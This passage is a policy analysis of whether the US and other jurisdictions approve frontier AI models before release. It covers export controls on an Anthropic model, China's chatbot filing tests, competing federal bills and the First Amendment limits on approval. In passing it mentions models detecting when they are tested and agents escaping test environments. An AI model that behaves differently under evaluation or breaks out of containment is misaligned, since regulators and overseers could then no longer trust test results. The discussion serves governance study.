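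The military-intelligence provision would fit a ban on supplying the Chinese military, but Anthropic already prohibited access from within China. The department would have to show why protecting the models from a few intelligence services required a licence for every foreign user, including those in allied countries.

Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House questioned the procedure as well. In a letter of 18 June, they asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what would lead the department to withdraw the requirement and who would decide. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed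 the decision and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review, which makes many other objections harder to raise. The department lifted the controls soon after the lawsuit began, so the court may never need to rule on them.

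Even if the department's reading is right, export law gives it no general power over releases within the United States. Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. A developer that had already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, though it would have lost its foreign market and possibly some of its own engineers.

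### Whether this is licensing

The administration's main evidence is the wording of the order. Section 3(c) rules out a licence requirement, no company faces a penalty under the order for declining a review, and the White House says decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Some independent evidence also supports the administration's view. OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials about a month before the model's launch, so its cooperation began before the action against Anthropic. CAISI's testing agreements also predate the order.

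Critics reply that companies now know what can happen if officials are unhappy. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every later model. It says the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise", and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

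The GPT-5.6 case gives this argument some support. OpenAI accepted the limits exactly two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, and its stated reason implies that it expected that refusing would delay the wider release. After 12 June, nobody would have needed to threaten OpenAI with export controls, and there is no public evidence that anyone did.

The secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out its Democratic counterpart. Outsiders couldn't easily detect this while the list of partners and the selection criteria remain secret. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon when it received the letter, and Just Security notes that this led to speculation that the government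 was singling it out. Publishing the criteria would help address such suspicions, whether or not they are justified.

A developer that disagrees with the government also has no clear way to appeal. The order creates no enforceable rights, and the framework has not been published, so it is not publicly known whether it includes an appeal process. A company under export controls can apply for a licence or go to court, but either could take longer than the few months that a frontier model stays ahead of its competitors.

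A company can release a model without a review and not violate the order, so the review is not legally a licence. In practice, it comes close to one for the few developers whose models worry officials, especially Anthropic. Anthropic's promise to cooperate over future models was part of the basis for lifting the controls, and the department could cite a broken promise as grounds for restoring them.

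A real licence would give the company some security, because the holder can point to it when an official changes their mind and can usually expect reasons and a hearing before losing it. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards, but three days after launch it still lost the right to offer the model to foreigners. The present system therefore imposes some of the burdens of licensing without this protection.

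Some critics of the process still want the government to review models. An article in Just Security argues that the order's main flaw is that the review is voluntary, so it can't bind a developer "who would rather not be bound". Frazier and Rozenshtein thought even the 90-day review in the May draft was worthwhile despite drawbacks such as later releases and the risk that officials would favour some companies. They wanted Congress to provide the stability that the White House had not.

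Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. A statute could also cover dangers that export law handles poorly, such as an American criminal using an American model to attack an American hospital.

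## Whether any regime can approve a model for deployment

No authority in the EU or the United States can approve a general-purpose AI model for release the way a medicines regulator approves a drug. China comes closest, because a public chatbot there can't launch until officials accept its filing. Two proposals in Washington would let the government stop a dangerous model, but neither would make developers wait for permission.

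### Four tests for approval

A regime has an approval process, in the ordinary sense, if it meets four conditions:

- An authority examines the model before release.
- Releasing the model without the authority's consent is unlawful.
- The authority can refuse consent, using criteria it has published.
- A positive decision has legal effect, such as a right to sell the model until the authority revokes it for stated reasons.

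If developers don't need consent to deploy a model, the examination is only advisory. If the criteria are secret, a developer can't prepare for the review or show a court that a refusal was wrong. If a positive decision has no legal effect, a company can cooperate fully and still lose its market within days of launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

| Regime | Examination before release | Consent required | Refusal on published criteria | Effect of a positive decision |
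|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model rules | Not required | No | No | No such decision exists |
| EU certification by a notified body | Yes, of the system | Yes | Yes | A certificate that allows sale of the system |
| EU certification by self-assessment | None by an authority | No | No | None |
| US state laws | No | No; New York requires only a filing | No | None |
| US federal review | Yes, if the developer volunteers | Not in law | No; the framework is unpublished | None known |

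Only certification by a notified body meets all four conditions, and it covers systems such as face-identification software, not the models inside them. The Commission has an emergency power to keep a model off the market, but choosing not to use it doesn't amount to approving the model.

Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Almost every evaluation body they mapped lacks the power to act on its findings.

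### Medical devices and intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices of moderate or high risk before sale. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker seeks "clearance" by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale with the same intended use. New types of low-risk or moderate-risk device have a separate route, and the riskiest devices need full approval, usually based on clinical trials. Whether EU device law applies also depends on the purpose the maker states, and a notified body must assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

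Suppose a company uses the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples to build a tool that reads hospital notes and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It tests the tool on the records of 2,000 patients, 200 of whom had sepsis. The tool flags 180 of those 200 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 1,800. It catches 90% of cases, and a third of its 270 warnings are false. A reviewer can compare these figures with those of existing tools and weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm.

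Nobody can do the same calculation for the model itself. It has no defined group of patients, no single task and no equivalent product with the same use. A regulator could test it on sepsis, but the result would show little about its advice on drug interactions, let alone its ability to write malware. Its provider can also avoid device law by not marketing it for medical purposes, even if doctors consult it every day.

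The FDA acknowledged some of these difficulties in a November 2024 discussion paper for its digital health advisers. A generative model can answer the same question differently each time, and a device maker that builds on someone else's model may know little about its training data. In October 2023, the FDA said that none of the devices it had authorised used generative AI or a large language model.

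In 2025 a German company obtained European certification for Prof. Valmed, an assistant that uses a language model to help doctors make decisions about diagnosis and treatment. The certificate covers the assistant for its stated purpose, so another company that built a medical product on the same language model would need its own certificate.

### Security authorisation for US government use

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government's process for authorizing cloud services for federal use. In the traditional version, an outside assessor checks the service against a published catalogue of security controls, such as encryption, access rights and activity logs. The highest level has about 400. A federal agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. By law, other agencies can presume the assessment is adequate, so they don't have to repeat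 it.

FedRAMP has published criteria, and its decisions have legal effect. AI products have received authorisation, including Google's Gemini app, which was authorised at the highest level in March 2025. But the process assesses whether a service protects the government's data. A model that gave detailed advice on growing a pathogen could still pass if it ran on well-protected servers. Private customers can also buy services without authorisation, so a refusal wouldn't keep a model off the general market.

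### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and a filing for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes general chatbots. The process has four steps:

1. The provider assesses its own service, or hires an outside body to do so, and writes a report.
2. It sends the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
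3. Provincial officials review the documents, test the service and pass the application to the national office.
4. If the national office accepts the application, the service receives a filing number, which the provider must display.

If a model's provider has already filed, a company building on that model can usually complete a simpler local registration. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 accepted services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025.

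A technical document of February 2024 set out what to test, and a national standard replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or intellectual property. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question.

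This is a real approval process for public services, though officials have more discretion than the pass marks suggest. According to Wei and Heim, providers still have duties after launch: they must give users a way to report problems and must report illegal content to the government.

A Chinese company can train a model and use it internally without filing, and can probably publish the weights for foreign users. The tests in the filing process mainly concern what a chatbot writes, so they would reveal little about whether an agent could break out of a test environment. China can set numerical pass marks because its officials have decided which answers are unacceptable, but no regulator has an equivalent pass mark for loss of control.

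### Amodei's plan

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws, chip export controls and data collection were "not enough". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), his more recent proposal, sets out five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace of progress. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

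Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A waiting period gives outsiders time to examine a model, but it isn't approval, because the company can go ahead when the period ends unless someone intervenes. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, which is closer to a veto than to a licence that every developer must obtain.

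The plan's critics want different things. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is far too short and favors stopping development altogether.

### Two bills to block dangerous models

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Its main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July, after a discussion draft circulated in June. The first column below relies on Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic's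 weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), and the second on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a licence from the Commerce Department |
| Main ground for blocking a model | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Imminent catastrophic risk, with similar figures |
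| Who can block it | A federal court, if the department petitions | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to a hearing and court review |
| Assessor finds an imminent danger | Must tell the department within 72 hours | Must tell the Secretary within 72 hours |
| Consent needed before release | No | No |
| State frontier AI laws | Overridden | Overridden |

Under Anthropic's draft, the court would not defer to the department or the assessors. Hashim reports that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available, though a judge would presumably hear about that from the department. The draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim therefore argues that a dangerous model could become harder to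 stop than it is now.

Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the wording on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft still shows lawmakers what a company would settle for.

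The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of developer. All must meet the same compute test as in California. The upper two also depend on revenue and spending, counted over three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

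Unlike California's revenue test, the spending test can catch a heavily funded start-up with modest sales.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would require large developers to register and undergo annual compliance audits. They could not develop or deploy a frontier model without a current registration. Like New York's filing, registration would involve no safety test, but the penalty would be $10,000 a day instead of $1,000.

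Very large developers would also need a licensed assessor. The assessor would judge whether a developer reduces risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much as a medicines regulator judges a drug. However, the assessor would report at least every six months, and again if new information undermined an earlier finding, but wouldn't have to clear each release. If reports were due on 1 January and 1 July 2029, a company could release a model on 1 February without waiting for an assessment of it. An unfavourable report wouldn't stop the release unless the danger was imminent and the Secretary acted.

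The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so a suspension could last 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and violating one could cost $10 million a day. These orders would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, though they could still try to justify them on other grounds.

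Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft bill creates an approval process. The FRONTIER Act comes closer, since it has licensed assessors and a quicker way to block a model. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a separate House bill that would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the bill since its referral to two committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the new Democratic majorities to be more interested in such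 laws, but the White House may resist.

### The case for requiring approval

A regulator can fine a company after its model causes harm, but it can't recall downloaded weights or end an epidemic by banning the model that helped start it. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that governments often regulate after a disaster. The United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that this pattern could be fatal with AI that surpasses human intelligence, because people might not get a chance to recover and write better rules.

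Developers also have weak incentives to wait. Suppose a company expects to earn $300 million a month from a new model, and its safety team wants two more months of testing. The delay would cost $600 million. If the model caused a catastrophe, most victims would be outside the company, which could pay for damage only up to the value of its assets. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". An approval requirement would make competitors wait too, so a company would lose less by being careful.

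Companies have some reasons to be careful even without a law. Amodei says that good safety practices have helped Anthropic recruit staff, which pushes other companies to copy them. This pressure probably works best for visible, cheap practices and is less likely to persuade a company to give up two months of sales.

A simple calculation shows what the argument for approval depends on. Let p be the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe if released without review, L the cost of the catastrophe, d the chance that a review would prevent it, and C the cost of the review, including delay. Approval is worthwhile if:

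p × d × L > C

If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a review costs $2 billion, a review that would prevent half of such catastrophes is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe, p, is above 0.4%. If it would prevent only one in twenty, p must be above 4%. These figures are invented, but they show that high stakes alone don't justify requiring approval, because the review must also be fairly good at finding and stopping the danger.

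### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that no validated test can show that a frontier model is safe. Models can often detect tests, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment. An authority that required proof of safety might approve no models, but if it accepted a well-written safety argument instead, it might approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence.

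Supporters can reply that an authority doesn't need to prove a model safe to recognise some unsafe ones. It could refuse release if testers repeatedly got past the safeguards against helping with biological weapons, or if the company couldn't keep its agents inside a test environment. These criteria would miss some dangers, so approval should mean only that the model had passed specific tests, which is easier to defend than a general certificate of safety.

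Another objection is delay. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory government testing before release. Under that proposal, the testers could not block a model, and developers could release it if the testers missed their deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore be limited by the agency's capacity to test models on time.

Suppose an office can run five reviews at once and each takes 60 days, so it can complete about 30 a year. If developers submit 40 models a year, about ten will go unreviewed under a rule that allows release at the deadline. Without that rule, the queue will grow by about ten models a year. More staff would help, as would faster reviews of minor updates. But even a well-run review would take up much of the short time in which a model leads its competitors.

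Officials could also use approval to favour particular companies, and the Center for American Progress already fears this under the federal review. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce the risk.

Using private assessors creates a different problem, because developers choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The FRONTIER Act's licences should help, but the bill would also protect assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier companies.

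Finally, approval could protect large companies from competition. If approval cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of a $10 billion development budget but 20% of a $100 million one. High thresholds would exempt most small companies, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the costs. A large customer might, for example, demand the same paperwork from an exempt supplier. A low threshold based on compute alone would threaten competition more than the FRONTIER Act's high spending tests.

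### Constitutional and administrative limits in the United States

An American approval law would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher think the answer depends on which part of a model the law restricts:

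- Training algorithms probably have some protection, because engineers write them and use them to exchange ideas.
- Weights probably don't, because they are numbers that instruct a machine and people don't read them to learn what someone else thinks.
- Text that a person produces with a model probably has protection as that person's speech.

The closest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and needed a government licence to publish it. A district court treated his source code, the version people can read, as speech. In 1999 an appeals panel also ruled for him. Mark and Scher interpret the panel's decision as denying protection to object code, the version a computer runs, but it left that question open. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's ruling, so it is not binding.

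A licensing process can be lawful if it has enough safeguards, even if releasing a model counts as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a short deadline, prompt court review, and proof from the censor that a ban was justified. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have time limits, and the Secretary must justify them at an expedited hearing. Anthropic's draft follows *Freedman* more closely, because the department would have to go to court before blocking anything. Critics dislike that requirement, but it may make the draft easier to defend.

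Whether a US agency could defend refusing a model would also depend on its reasons. It would have a reasonable case for blocking a model that could help someone release a pathogen, but it would almost certainly lose if it refused a chatbot over the political opinions in its output. It therefore could not copy much of China's test.

Administrative law creates a more immediate obstacle. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance. A president therefore could not safely base an approval system on an old statute that never mentions AI models. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so Congress would have to define terms such as "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" carefully.

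Congress would then have to choose between writing detailed tests into a statute, where they could be out of date within a year, and leaving them to an agency. The agency would normally have to publish a proposal, consider comments and explain its decision, and companies could sue over the result. Mark and Scher consider these procedures the largest legal obstacle to approval, because AI may change faster than the rules. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write their main rules, which is quick for a federal agency but longer than Anthropic took to go from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2.
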